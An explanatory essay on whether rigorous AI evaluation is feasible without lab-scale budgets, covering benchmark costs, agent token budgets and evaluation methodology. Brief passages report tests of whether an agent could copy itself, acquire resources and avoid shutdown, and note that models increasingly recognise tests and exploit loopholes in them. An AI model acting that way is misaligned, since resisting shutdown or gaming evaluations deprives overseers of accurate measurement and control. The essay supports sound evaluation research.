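# Whether rigorous AI evaluation research is feasible without lab-scale resources

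## What evaluation research involves and why it was thought cheap

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare one system with another. Developers usually publish test results in a document that accompanies a new model, and buyers and officials rely on those results. The European Union's AI Act even uses benchmarks to identify models that pose systemic risks, as Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*

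Universities and nonprofits often hear that evaluation is the part of AI research still open to them, because testing a model does not require training one. There is a good deal of truth in this, but much of the advice dates from a time when testing a model meant sending it questions and marking the answers, which is now only part of the work.

### The parts of an evaluation

The simplest way to evaluate a language model, which takes in text and produces text, is to ask it fixed questions. In 2022 a Stanford team tested 30 models this way with a benchmark called HELM, described in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani et al., 2022). The team typically sent a model five worked examples followed by a question, then used software to score the response.

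If a developer keeps a model on its own computers, outside researchers send it questions through an API, a paid interface. If the developer has published the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, researchers can run it on their own hardware. API providers bill by the token, a unit of text of about three quarters of an English word. HELM's 17.4 million queries came to about 12.2 billion tokens, or about 700 tokens each, which is roughly a page of text.

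An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a browser. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, the evaluation researcher Beth Barnes described how her team tested whether an agent could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. To build the agent, they wrote a small amount of code that let a language model execute commands and read the results in a loop. They added tools for using a computer and the internet, trained the model further to use them well, and put it in a suitable setting, such as a server.

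The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and working loop. A separate program, the harness, starts each task, runs the agent in its test environment, records what happens and scores the outcome. This can take a long time. OpenAI's MLE-bench gives an agent 24 hours for each of 75 machine-learning competitions, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). According to the same article, an agent's score measures the combination of model, scaffold and token budget (the most tokens the agent may use before the harness stops it). Two teams can therefore test the same model on the same tasks and honestly report different scores.

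The amount of work a test takes also depends on the claim it has to support. Apollo Research's *A Starter Guide For Evals*, from January 2024, distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. For example, a model might be capable of creating a new pandemic virus but never do so in practice. Showing that a model can do something requires a convincing success, but showing that it cannot is usually much more work, because it requires evidence that better prompts, tools or training would not have drawn the ability out.

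### Running tests, building tests and studying tests

People use "evaluation research" for three different jobs. The first is running existing tests on each new model and publishing the scores. The second is building new tests. The third is studying the tests themselves to find out whether they measure what they are meant to, how noisy they are, and whether a score predicts anything outside the test.

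The cost of running tests is mostly model usage, which has to be paid for again with every new release. Building a test mostly takes people's time, though the builders also have to try it on several models to learn whether it works. Studying tests can cost almost nothing if the data is already public. Liang and colleagues released every prompt and model response from HELM, so a student with a laptop can reanalyse them.

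*A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals* is a shared document that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research started for newcomers and doctoral students. It has separate headings for building tests and for the "science of evals". It estimates that improving an existing test takes two days to a month, but warns that a serious attempt at a test of agents can take a small team several months.

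### The case for evaluation on a small budget

In 2025, training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, took more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Asking ChatGPT a question without extended reasoning cost less than a penny, according to *RL for LLMs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown (2026). *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) found that purely academic teams had become less common in research that needs a lot of computing, especially on large general-purpose models. Evaluation work that needed only an API key looked like a way for academics to take part in that research again.

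Outsiders also have no product to defend. An essay in Communications of the ACM credits the "lack of a muzzle" with letting academic security researchers find weaknesses in models and talk about them. Reuel and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by third parties, on seven social impacts including bias, privacy and environmental effects. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, while third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

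This is good evidence that outsiders can do the work, since they had already done it, but it does not cover all evaluation research. The comparison left out joint tests by developers and specialist evaluators in areas such as biosecurity, and only developers have the facts on some subjects, such as the origin of training data.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) addressed academics who felt that ChatGPT had made their research pointless. It described a similar moment in 2005, when a Google researcher presented a translation system trained on more than a trillion words and academics in the room despaired of competing. By 2013, an academic group with modest hardware had convincingly won a contest in translation into English.

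Their case for evaluation is that developers train models towards a measure of success, so a poor measure limits the gains from more computing. As models improve, their remaining errors become subtler and the old measures miss more of them. Adding computers and raw data brings predictably diminishing returns, whereas a better measure depends on careful thought and can be worthwhile "even with limited access to scale".

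Bommasani (2022), in *Evaluation for Change*, made a more political argument. Money and computing are concentrated in a few institutions, so a field that follows resources follows their priorities. Evaluation can let more people set the field's goals. He also argued that benchmarks have become cheaper to build. Older ones had to include training data for the task, which made up about 80% of SQuAD, a well-known reading test. Newer models need only a few examples in the prompt, so a benchmark's builders can avoid most of that expense.

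The advice also has support inside the labs. In The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, an edited interview, Brown discusses what academics can do without large amounts of computing and says evaluations "are the one I consistently point to". He adds that OpenAI gets a lot of value from outside tests, which supports his advice but also gives OpenAI an interest in it. Apollo Research, a nonprofit when it wrote its guide, told newcomers that the field requires less background knowledge than many others and that they could contribute from very early on.

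These claims are more modest than the slogan that evaluation is cheap. Saphra and colleagues and Bommasani mainly defend the design of better tests and measures, while Apollo Research is talking about getting started. *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* says that evaluation research is unusually easy to begin, but that even a good idea can be very hard to carry out well.

### What counts as rigorous

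Reuel and colleagues describe scientific rigour as systematic, transparent and reproducible methodology. That is a sensible start, but a team could meet that standard and still measure the wrong thing, or measure the right thing with a badly configured model. Four demands define rigour more completely.

1. **The test measures what it claims to measure.** A model that met the questions during training may be remembering the answers. Researchers call this contamination. There is a newer problem too: Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, write that models now more commonly tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in them.
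2. **The result is precise enough for the claim.** On a test of 100 questions, a lead of two percentage points is two questions. That may do for a rough screening. It will not support an announcement that one model has overtaken another.
3. **The model had a fair chance to show its ability.** The effort to draw out a model's best performance is called elicitation. Liang and colleagues found that details of the prompt could move accuracy from 30% to 80% for the same model on the same material.
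4. **Others can check the work.** They need the tasks, prompts, outputs and scoring code, and preferably the same version of the model.

The cost of meeting each demand depends on the claim. A small budget can be enough to meet all four in a study showing that a chatbot gives worse answers in one dialect than in another, but not in a study claiming that no one could use a model to break into a power company's network.

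"Lab-scale resources" means the money, computing power, staff and model access that only the leading AI developers and a few state-backed bodies have. Full access to the weights of an unreleased model qualifies, but a bill of several thousand dollars does not, even if a doctoral student would struggle to pay it.

### HELM and its bill

HELM shows how far the premise that evaluation is cheap held in 2022. It tested language models on 42 scenarios, each a task in a particular domain and language. Before HELM, developers and researchers had tested these models on an average of 17.9% of its core scenarios, which left little basis for comparing them. Liang and colleagues raised that figure to 96% and tested the models under common conditions.

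The API fees came to $38,001. Fees for a single model ranged from $85 for OpenAI's code-cushman-001 to $10,926 for AI21's J1-Jumbo, according to Hugging Face. The models with public weights used about 19,500 GPU-hours in total, with each taking between 540 and 4,200. Hugging Face puts the total cost at roughly $100,000, which implies a little over $3 per GPU-hour.

Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier language model at $50 million to $100 million, so testing all 30 models in HELM cost at most 0.2% as much as training one such model. Later researchers found that a small fraction of HELM's computing would have produced nearly the same ranking.

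Tests with fixed questions have also stayed affordable. *MedHELM* (2025), a medical suite of 35 benchmarks, cost an estimated $11,739 to run on nine models, or about $1,300 each. Much of that went to grading. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, generating the answers cost $43, and grading them with a panel of language models cost $772.

Money was not the only constraint, though. The HELM paper has 50 authors, and the team chose its scenarios partly by what limited engineering resources allowed. They tested some closed models, including one from Anthropic, but not Google's PaLM or DeepMind's Gopher, which they expected to be quite accurate. They had only a limited understanding of how far contamination affected the results. They also used simple, generic prompts for every model and acknowledged that more sophisticated prompts could produce stronger results and perhaps even different findings. Their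 approach compares models fairly under equal conditions, but it provides only weak evidence of the most that any one model can do.

So HELM, which had one of the best-staffed academic teams in the field, did very well on letting others check the work but less well on elicitation. Bommasani, one of its lead authors, recommended evaluation as a route to wider participation in an essay at the time. The same essay cites HELM's costs as proof that evaluations can themselves be resource-intensive, and notes that the people who build them are concentrated at elite universities and very large companies.

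The other advocates make similar qualifications. Apollo Research's list of helpful skills includes fine-tuning (further training that changes a model's weights), reinforcement learning and software engineering, and the guide treats work with state-of-the-art models as necessary for claims about maximum ability. In the Transcript Desk interview, Brown and his interviewer, Francois Chaubard, later doubt that a university could have produced the later versions of ARC-AGI, a family of puzzle benchmarks. They cite the money and sustained effort required, and the little credit academia gives for maintenance.

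Much useful safety research, however, evidently doesn't need the newest model. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* rated safety papers by how much they depended on capable models, and judged that only 1.9% of those from 2025 depended on frontier models. The share was 7.3% among the most-cited quarter of papers in the whole sample. But evaluation papers depended on capable models more than theory papers did, and research on an older model can't show whether the newest one is dangerous.

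The systems being tested have also changed since 2022. According to Brown's slides, reasoning models scale up the computing used for each answer, whereas earlier progress came mainly from scaling up training. A typical test is no longer a single question that costs about a penny to run, and one agent test can cost thousands of dollars. HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to the project's documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

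A rigorous study may now need money for model usage, both to run the tasks once and to give agents token budgets large enough to show what they can do. It may also need many tasks and repeated runs for precise results, engineers to build and maintain test environments, and skilled people whose performance can be compared with the model's scores. The team needs permission to test, and a model that stays the same long enough for someone else to repeat the work. Some questions also require fine-tuning or access to the weights. *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, by Bucknall and Trager, examines the minimum access each kind of safety research requires, which an ordinary API key does not always provide. Teams that lack one of these resources can look to open-weight models, which anyone may download, to developers' access programmes, or to public and philanthropic funders.

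## What it costs to run an evaluation once

HELM's bill was fairly easy to estimate in advance, because a query took about 700 tokens and the model answered it in one step. With agents, nobody knows beforehand how many steps a task will take. The arithmetic is still simple:

> Cost = models × tasks × runs × (fresh input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price) + grading + machine time

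A run is one attempt by one model at one task. With runs set to one, the formula gives the least a team can pay for a complete set of results. The cost is multiplied by each term in front of the brackets, so testing six similarly priced models costs six times as much as testing one, and attempting each task six times would multiply the bill by six again. Models differ in how many tokens they use, so teams calculate the cost for each model separately and add them up.

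Input is the text the scaffold sends to the model. Output is the text the model produces, including any reasoning before its answer. Output costs several times as much per token as input.

Input is either new or cached because a model keeps no memory between requests. At every step, the scaffold has to resend the whole history, including the instructions, every earlier command, and the results. If each of 100 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the history ends up 200,000 tokens long, but the scaffold has sent about 10 million tokens in total, nearly all of which the model had already processed. Developers cache that earlier processing and charge much less for reusing it. Some, including OpenAI, charge a little extra for adding new text to the cache.

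### A worked example

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. According to OpenAI's documentation, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model cost $10 per million tokens of ordinary input and $50 per million tokens of output. Reading from the cache cost 90% less than ordinary input, and writing to it cost 25% more.

Take one run of a fairly long agent task. The token counts here are assumed, and the prices are real.

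| | Tokens (assumed) | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input read from the cache | 4.5 million | $1.00 | $4.50 |
| New input, written to the cache | 0.4 million | $12.50 | $5.00 |
| Output | 0.1 million | $50.00 | $5.00 |
| One run | 5.0 million | | $14.50 |

A benchmark of 100 such tasks, run once, costs $1,450. Comparing six models at this price would cost $8,700.

Output makes up 2% of the tokens but about a third of the bill. Caching affects the bill even more. If OpenAI charged the ordinary rate for all 4.9 million input tokens, a run would cost $54 and the benchmark $5,400. A cache only works while the beginning of the text stays the same, so a scaffold that changes its opening instructions at every step, for example by inserting the current time, could nearly quadruple the bill without anyone noticing until it arrives.

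OpenAI doubles the input and cache rates for any request with more than 272,000 input tokens, and raises the output rate by 50%. The example therefore assumes that the scaffold shortens its history before it gets that long. OpenAI also halves its prices for work sent through two slower services, Batch and Flex. Batch suits fixed questions, which a team can submit all at once, but it works poorly for agents because an agent can't choose its next command until it has the result of the last one.

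Machine time usually adds little to the cost. OpenAI rents out isolated computing environments for $0.03 to $1.92 per 20-minute session, depending on memory, according to *Flagship models*, its price list from October 2026. A two-hour run would cost $0.72 in a 4-gigabyte environment and $11.52 in the largest one, which has 64 gigabytes. The higher figure is almost as much as the tokens cost in the example. Each web search adds a cent, plus the cost of the tokens in the results.

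Grading is nearly free when a short program can check the answers, but if another language model has to read and mark long answers, the team also pays for that model's tokens. When the model under test is cheap, grading can cost more than running it, as happened with Gemini 2.0 Flash in MedHELM.

The choice of model affects the total more than any of these factors. On the same price list, GPT-6.1 Sol cost a fifth as much as Astra for ordinary input and output, and GPT-6 Luna cost a hundredth as much. With the same assumed token counts, 100 tasks would cost $245 on Sol and $14.50 on Luna. Prices also change quickly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI charged $8 for input and $40 for output on Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and cut the price of cached input from $1.00 to $0.40. If the surcharge for cache writes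 stayed at 25%, the $1,450 benchmark would now cost $980 on the new model.

### What evaluators have paid for agent tests

The best public figures on the cost of evaluating agents come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project hosted at Princeton University. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, with tasks such as fixing bugs in real software, reproducing the results of research papers, finding information on live websites and handling airline customers' requests. Their 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each. The project was supported by grants from Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and Princeton, and OpenAI gave credits for testing its models.

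HAL varied the benchmark, the model and the scaffold. Most earlier results had come from different teams using different scaffolds, so nobody could tell whether a gap between two models' scores came from the models or the scaffolds. HAL also recorded the dollar cost of every evaluation alongside its accuracy, which few leaderboards did.

In that record, cost and accuracy were only weakly related, which makes it the most useful part for anyone with a small budget. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, a combination of model and scaffold that cost $171 was two percentage points more accurate than one that cost $1,577, according to Hugging Face. On GAIA, which combines web search with reasoning, one agent got 28.5% of the answers right for $2,828, while another got 57.6% right for $1,686. The most expensive model was among those with the best accuracy for their cost on only one of the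 nine benchmarks.

A poor choice of scaffold can waste a great deal of money, but a team can't assume that the cheap configuration will always be good enough, because the better scaffold depended on the model. On Online Mind2Web, Anthropic's models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's with the other. The only way to find the cheap and accurate combination was to pay to test several, which is roughly what the $40,000 was spent on.

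In HAL, the average cost of evaluating one agent on one benchmark ranged from $13 for ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, to more than $450 for Online Mind2Web. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that evaluating Claude Opus 4.1, one of the most expensive models of the time, on Online Mind2Web would cost about $20,000, so they didn't run it. That one result would have raised the project's cost by about half. According to Hugging Face, an independent reproduction of HAL cost about $46,000 for 242 complete evaluations, or about $190 each.

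These figures use token prices from September 2025, and newer models have since replaced all nine that the HAL team tested. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) is a better source for current costs. Version 5 of its Intelligence Index, from October 2026, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score. Many of the tests are agent tasks.

Among the ten highest-scoring models, the average cost per task ran from $0.96 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to $13.04 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the highest score, cost $10.04. GPT-6 Astra cost $6.24, and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27 and scored within four points of Opus 5.5. Most of these results come from the models' maximum effort setting. A lower setting can cut the cost about tenfold, but it also lowers the score. A hundred tasks at these averages would cost between $96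 and $1,304, so the $1,450 in the worked example is the cost of a demanding test on an expensive model. It is about twice what Artificial Analysis (2026) paid in September to run GPT-6 Astra on 100 coding tasks, at $7.09 each.

Price per token is a poor guide to the cost of running an evaluation. Anthropic charged $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. That was 60% less than OpenAI charged for Astra, yet each task cost 60% more on Opus. A trial on about ten tasks gives a much better estimate.

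The tests themselves have also become more expensive. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, the company spent $3,013.30 running the model on version 4.1.1 of the index, an average of $1.67 per task. On version 5 the average was $6.24, nearly four times as much, although OpenAI had not changed the model's token price. Artificial Analysis had replaced several older tests with harder ones that take more work to finish. Once the leading models do well on a benchmark, it can no longer separate them, and its replacement usually has longer tasks.

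Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the index in November, and that each task cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes. The model's output tokens were just under 1% of its input tokens, which suggests that the 2% in the worked example is realistic.

All of these costs are well below lab scale. A university group with an ordinary grant can pay $1,000 or $3,000 for a set of results, and a student can afford many of the cheaper combinations. Some of the spending is also unnecessary. Hugging Face points out that developers, academics and auditors often pay separately to run the same models on the same benchmarks, because most of them publish only a final score, which others can't build on.

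### Tests that train models

In some benchmarks, an agent does machine-learning research and trains models during the test, so the team running it pays for GPUs as well as tokens. In April 2026, Hugging Face estimated the cost of several such tests, assuming hourly prices of $2.50 for an H100, a powerful Nvidia GPU, and $1.50 for the less powerful A10. The token costs come from OpenAI models of 2024 and 2025, so the totals for MLE-bench and PaperBench are not a guide to what either would cost today.

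| Benchmark | What one evaluation involves | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 7 research-engineering tasks, up to 8 hours each on 1 to 6 H100s | $140–$840, GPUs only |
| The Well | 80 training runs of one new design, 12 hours each on an H100 | about $2,400 |
| MLE-bench | 75 machine-learning competitions, 24 hours each on an A10 | about $5,500 with o1-preview |
| PaperBench | 20 research papers to replicate, 12 hours each on an A10 | about $9,500 with o1 |

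Evaluation costs include hardware time as well as tokens. One pass through MLE-bench takes 1,800 GPU-hours, which comes to $2,700 before token costs. Using a cheaper model can't bring the total below that amount unless someone shortens the time limit. RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, also has a minimum cost set by its running time, because it gives agents the same hours and hardware as the human experts it compares them with.

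PaperBench looks like the same kind of test, but its costs are divided differently. At the same GPU prices, its hardware costs only about $360. Model usage was the largest cost, at $400 per paper or $8,000 for all 20, because o1 took a very long time to replicate a paper from scratch. Grading was the next largest. The benchmark grades the 20 replications on a total of 8,316 separate criteria, which a small model, o3-mini, could mark for $66 per paper. Grading with o1 would have cost about $830 per paper, or more than $16,000 in total, twice as much as the replications themselves. A newer model could make PaperBench much cheaper, or more expensive if it works for longer.

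The Well is a collection of 16 scientific datasets, on subjects such as fluid flow and supernova explosions, for comparing neural network designs. A design has no abilities until it is trained, so to evaluate it fairly, a researcher trains it on every dataset at five different learning rates (a setting that controls how much the network changes at each step of training), which makes 80 training runs. Evaluating a design therefore takes 80 times as much computing as training it once, the reverse of the old assumption that testing takes almost no computing compared with training.

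Agent benchmarks and tests that train models are also hard to shrink. Researchers could cut HELM's computing 100-fold or more, but Hugging Face puts the best comparable saving for agent benchmarks at 2- to 3.5-fold. It knows of no general method for shrinking tests that train models.

Designers can lower the cost of an evaluation by narrowing the test. OpenAI made a version of PaperBench that checks the agent's code without running it, partly because many groups couldn't afford the full benchmark. This halved the cost of running the agent and cut grading to $10 per paper, but it doesn't test whether the code reproduces the paper's results. Another benchmark, ResearchGym, limits the agent to $10 of model usage and 24 hours on one GPU per task. Its full protocol costs roughly $540 to $1,260, including three attempts at each task. A low score on ResearchGym means that the agent failed within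 those limits, and the same agent might do better with a larger budget.

### Falling prices and rising bills

Testing the best AI is getting more expensive, even though AI is getting much cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measured both trends with the same data. It combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model had used on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), a set of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software). Multiplying tokens by price gave the cost of running each benchmark on each model.

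They fitted an equation that predicts the logarithm of that cost from the model's score and the date, so the coefficient on the date shows how fast the cost falls for models with equal scores. They concluded that it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, counting only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

The cost of running whichever model held the record at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year.

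Both can be true because the second calculation doesn't hold ability fixed. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, computation becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, so the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. Record-setting models have tended to be larger and to reason for longer. Across all the models in the data, the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose.

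The direction of both trends is more certain than their size. There are only seven record-holding models for the science questions and five for each of the other benchmarks, which explains some of the gap between 3 and 18. For SWE-bench Verified, the closest of the three to current agent tests, the estimated yearly fall was 4.7-fold, but the data were too sparse to rule out no fall at all. The study left out newer agent benchmarks, which the researchers said were becoming prohibitively expensive.

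A later estimate shows an even steeper fall. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes work by the research group Epoch AI on the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. That price fell about 13-fold per year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for four hundredths of a cent, which cut the price of a 100-question test from about $30 to 4 cents.

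Roodman and Bye found that the price of achieving a given score fell at a rate of 75-fold per year just after a model first reached it, and 4.7-fold per year two years later. They suggest that a company can charge a premium while it has no competitors. They also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect stand-in for what AI costs in the market. None of the five benchmarks covers long agent tasks like those in HAL or MLE-bench, so the 13-fold figure may not apply to them.

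Together, the studies mean that what a budget buys depends heavily on what a team wants to test. Money that once paid for a modest test of GPT-4-level ability would now pay for an enormous one. But a team that always wants to test the best model on the hardest current benchmark can't count on its costs falling. Those costs have risen unevenly. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, it tied for first place on the Artificial Analysis index at about 40% of the cost per task of the model it tied with. By November the leader was Claude Fable 5.2, the most expensive of the 73 models whose costs Artificial Analysis compared.

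Gundlach and colleagues think rising costs have already changed who does this work. Academic groups struggle to test many models on many benchmarks, and private firms such as Artificial Analysis have taken over part of the job. These firms are independent of the developers but keep some information private. Gundlach and colleagues had to reconstruct Artificial Analysis's old prices from archived copies of its website.

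### Waiting for a lower price

A team without much money could wait for costs to fall, which looks sensible given what happened in the autumn of 2026. Artificial Analysis published its first results for GPT-6 Astra on September 9. Twenty days later, it reported in *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) that GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point lower than Astra on the version of its index then in use, at $0.72 per task against Astra's $3.26. By November 17, GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra at about 15% of its cost per task.

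The price of reaching a given score fell, but GPT-6 Astra cost the same in October as at its release. Developers sometimes cut the price of an existing model, as OpenAI did by 80% with o3, but Gundlach and colleagues found only one such change to a closed model in their data. A team that wants to know whether AI can do a certain task therefore benefits from waiting, because a cheaper model will soon be able to do it too. Waiting doesn't help a team find out whether GPT-6 Astra misleads its users, because GPT-6.2 Sol is a different model, and its equal score on science and coding tests is no evidence that it behaves the same way.

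Waiting for evaluation costs to fall creates a timing problem, even for questions about ability. Cottier (2025), in the May 2025 talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, started from the same two trends. Reasoning models tend to do better when more is spent on running them, so heavy spending today can reveal an ability that will soon be cheap enough for many people to use. Evaluators who wait until they can afford the test will discover the ability at about the time everyone else can afford it, which is too late for an early warning. Cottier guessed that thorough and timely evaluation would cost perhaps millions of dollars per year.

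The argument about timing seems right insofar as the test is meant to warn people. Epoch AI's figures give a rough idea of how much more it costs to test early. In the first months after a model reaches a new level of performance, the price of that level falls by about 66% per quarter. If that rate held and applied to the kind of task being tested, a test that costs $10,000 at the start would cost $3,400 after three months and about $1,200 after six. Running it immediately would cost nearly $9,000 more than waiting six months. That is a lot of money for a doctoral student, but very little for a government that needs to know whether a new model can break into hospital networks.

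A short delay while a model's price falls can be acceptable. Few people can use an expensive ability on a large scale, so a test three months after release may still come before most of the harm. This is less true when the danger comes from a few well-funded attackers, who can afford the early price. The delay also grows by months if a team waits until the model is affordable to start building its test.

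Cottier's estimate of millions covers monitoring new abilities in general, which no single team has to do alone. Plenty of evaluation research also has no deadline. A researcher studying whether a popular benchmark contains wrong answers, or whether a free chatbot gives worse medical advice in Swahili than in English, loses little by using a model that costs almost nothing. For the chatbot study, the cheap model is the right one to test because it is the one people use.

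Teams that need the newest model can still save money by preparing on an older or smaller one. With the token counts assumed earlier, ten complete rehearsals on GPT-6 Luna would cost $145, a tenth of the price of one pass on GPT-6 Astra. The rehearsals would expose broken tools, unclear instructions and faults in the grading. They would be less useful for the hardest tasks, because a weaker model may get stuck long before it reaches the step where the stronger one would struggle.

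## How larger token budgets change the result and the bill

The worked example assumed that every run would use 5 million tokens. In a real evaluation, researchers have to set a token limit, because an agent that hasn't solved a task may keep working until the harness stops it. If an agent needs 8 million tokens to finish a task but has a budget of 5 million, the harness records a failure that looks the same in the results as one by an agent that never had a workable idea.

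### Scores as a function of the budget

A team can keep this information by recording how many tokens each run had used when the agent first reached a correct answer. The score at a budget of *t* tokens is then:

> Score(t) = runs with a correct answer within t tokens ÷ all runs

The score can't fall as *t* grows. If it is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is a lower bound on what the agent can do, because some failed runs would probably have succeeded with more tokens. If it stopped rising long before that, extra tokens alone probably won't help, though a better scaffold might.

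A team can measure an agent's performance at several token budgets without paying for a separate run at each one. A run of 50 million tokens also shows how far the agent had got after 1 million and after 5 million, and recording those results adds almost nothing to the bill. This assumes that nobody told the agent its limit, since an agent that knows it has few tokens may work differently.

Much of the evidence on budgets comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) drew such curves for 12 models and seven benchmarks. They ran five of the benchmarks on six models dating from May 2025 to March 2026, three generations each of Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT. They added AISI's earlier results on two hacking benchmarks, covering ten models on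 one and five on the other.

All six models in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold. When a run's history passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier steps with a summary so the agent could continue beyond the model's context window. An agent could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, it received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. Five runs per task under each condition came to 23,880 runs, slightly more than in all of HAL.

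| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain above the usual budget | Had scores levelled off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (work in a terminal) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | No, for all six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | For some models |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mainly for the two oldest |
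| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | For most, but above the usual budget |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | Yes, within the usual budget |
| AISI's capture-the-flag tasks (short hacking puzzles) | 71 | – | 50 million | – | No, for all ten models |
| The Last Ones (an attack on a simulated company network) | 1 | – | 100 million | – | For two of five models |

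Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range. McFadyen and colleagues counted a score as levelled off if, over the last doubling of the budget, it rose at a rate of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small because evaluators already use large budgets for them. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks, but measures it from a budget of only 1 million tokens. The FrontierMath gain is large, but it was measured on 12 problems and varied widely between models.

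Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Letting agents revise their answers added 25.2 points when the harness flagged wrong answers, and 9.3 points when it didn't. The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any answer in it was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, and furthest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

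About 8% of AISI's hacking puzzles were solved only when agents had at least 10 million tokens. AISI also estimated each model's time horizon, meaning the length of task the model has an 80% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from about 2 hours to 14.

Small token budgets can also make progress look slower than it is. For models from the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. AISI had earlier estimated, from runs of up to 2.5 million tokens, that time horizons doubled every 4.7 months. If the same correction applied, the doubling time would be about three months.

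### One long attempt or several short ones

A team with 50 million tokens for a task can give the agent one attempt of that length or ten attempts of 5 million each. A long attempt leaves the agent time to explore, test its work and fix mistakes. Separate attempts help when an agent tends to start with a bad plan and stick to it.

McFadyen and colleagues compared a single attempt with ten attempts that shared the same total token budget. Splitting the budget raised the success rate from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. It added only about six points on TerminalBench and three each on SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, where a short attempt may end before the agent makes any progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath.

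These figures count a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. That is reasonable for a hacker, who can see whether a break-in worked, but a patient given ten different medical answers has no similar way to tell which is right.

The best choice can also lie in between. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as writing faster code, where a solution can always be improved. They compared the agents' progress with what repeated fresh attempts would achieve. If one group makes *n* attempts and an equally skilled group makes *m*, each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the first group has the best one are *n* to *m*. Ten times as many attempts therefore gives odds of 10 to 1, which is a 400-point lead on the Elo scale used in chess.

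Several agents beat that rate early on, but at the largest budgets all four had fallen below it on average. On one shape-packing puzzle, three sessions of about 33 million tokens beat one session of 100 million by 264 Elo points and ten sessions of 10 million by 355, which correspond to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons.

### How token needs grow with the length of the task

AISI compared the tokens agents needed with the time the same tasks take skilled people, using 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. For each task it took the cheapest successful run by any agent. The results roughly followed a power law:

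> Tokens needed = a × (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

Here *a* is a constant that sets the overall level. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens if *b* is 1.0, and five times as many if *b* is 0.7. A 40-hour, week-long task would therefore need between 13 and 40 times as many tokens as an hour-long one. If the hour-long task took 2 million tokens, the week-long task would take 26 to 80 million.

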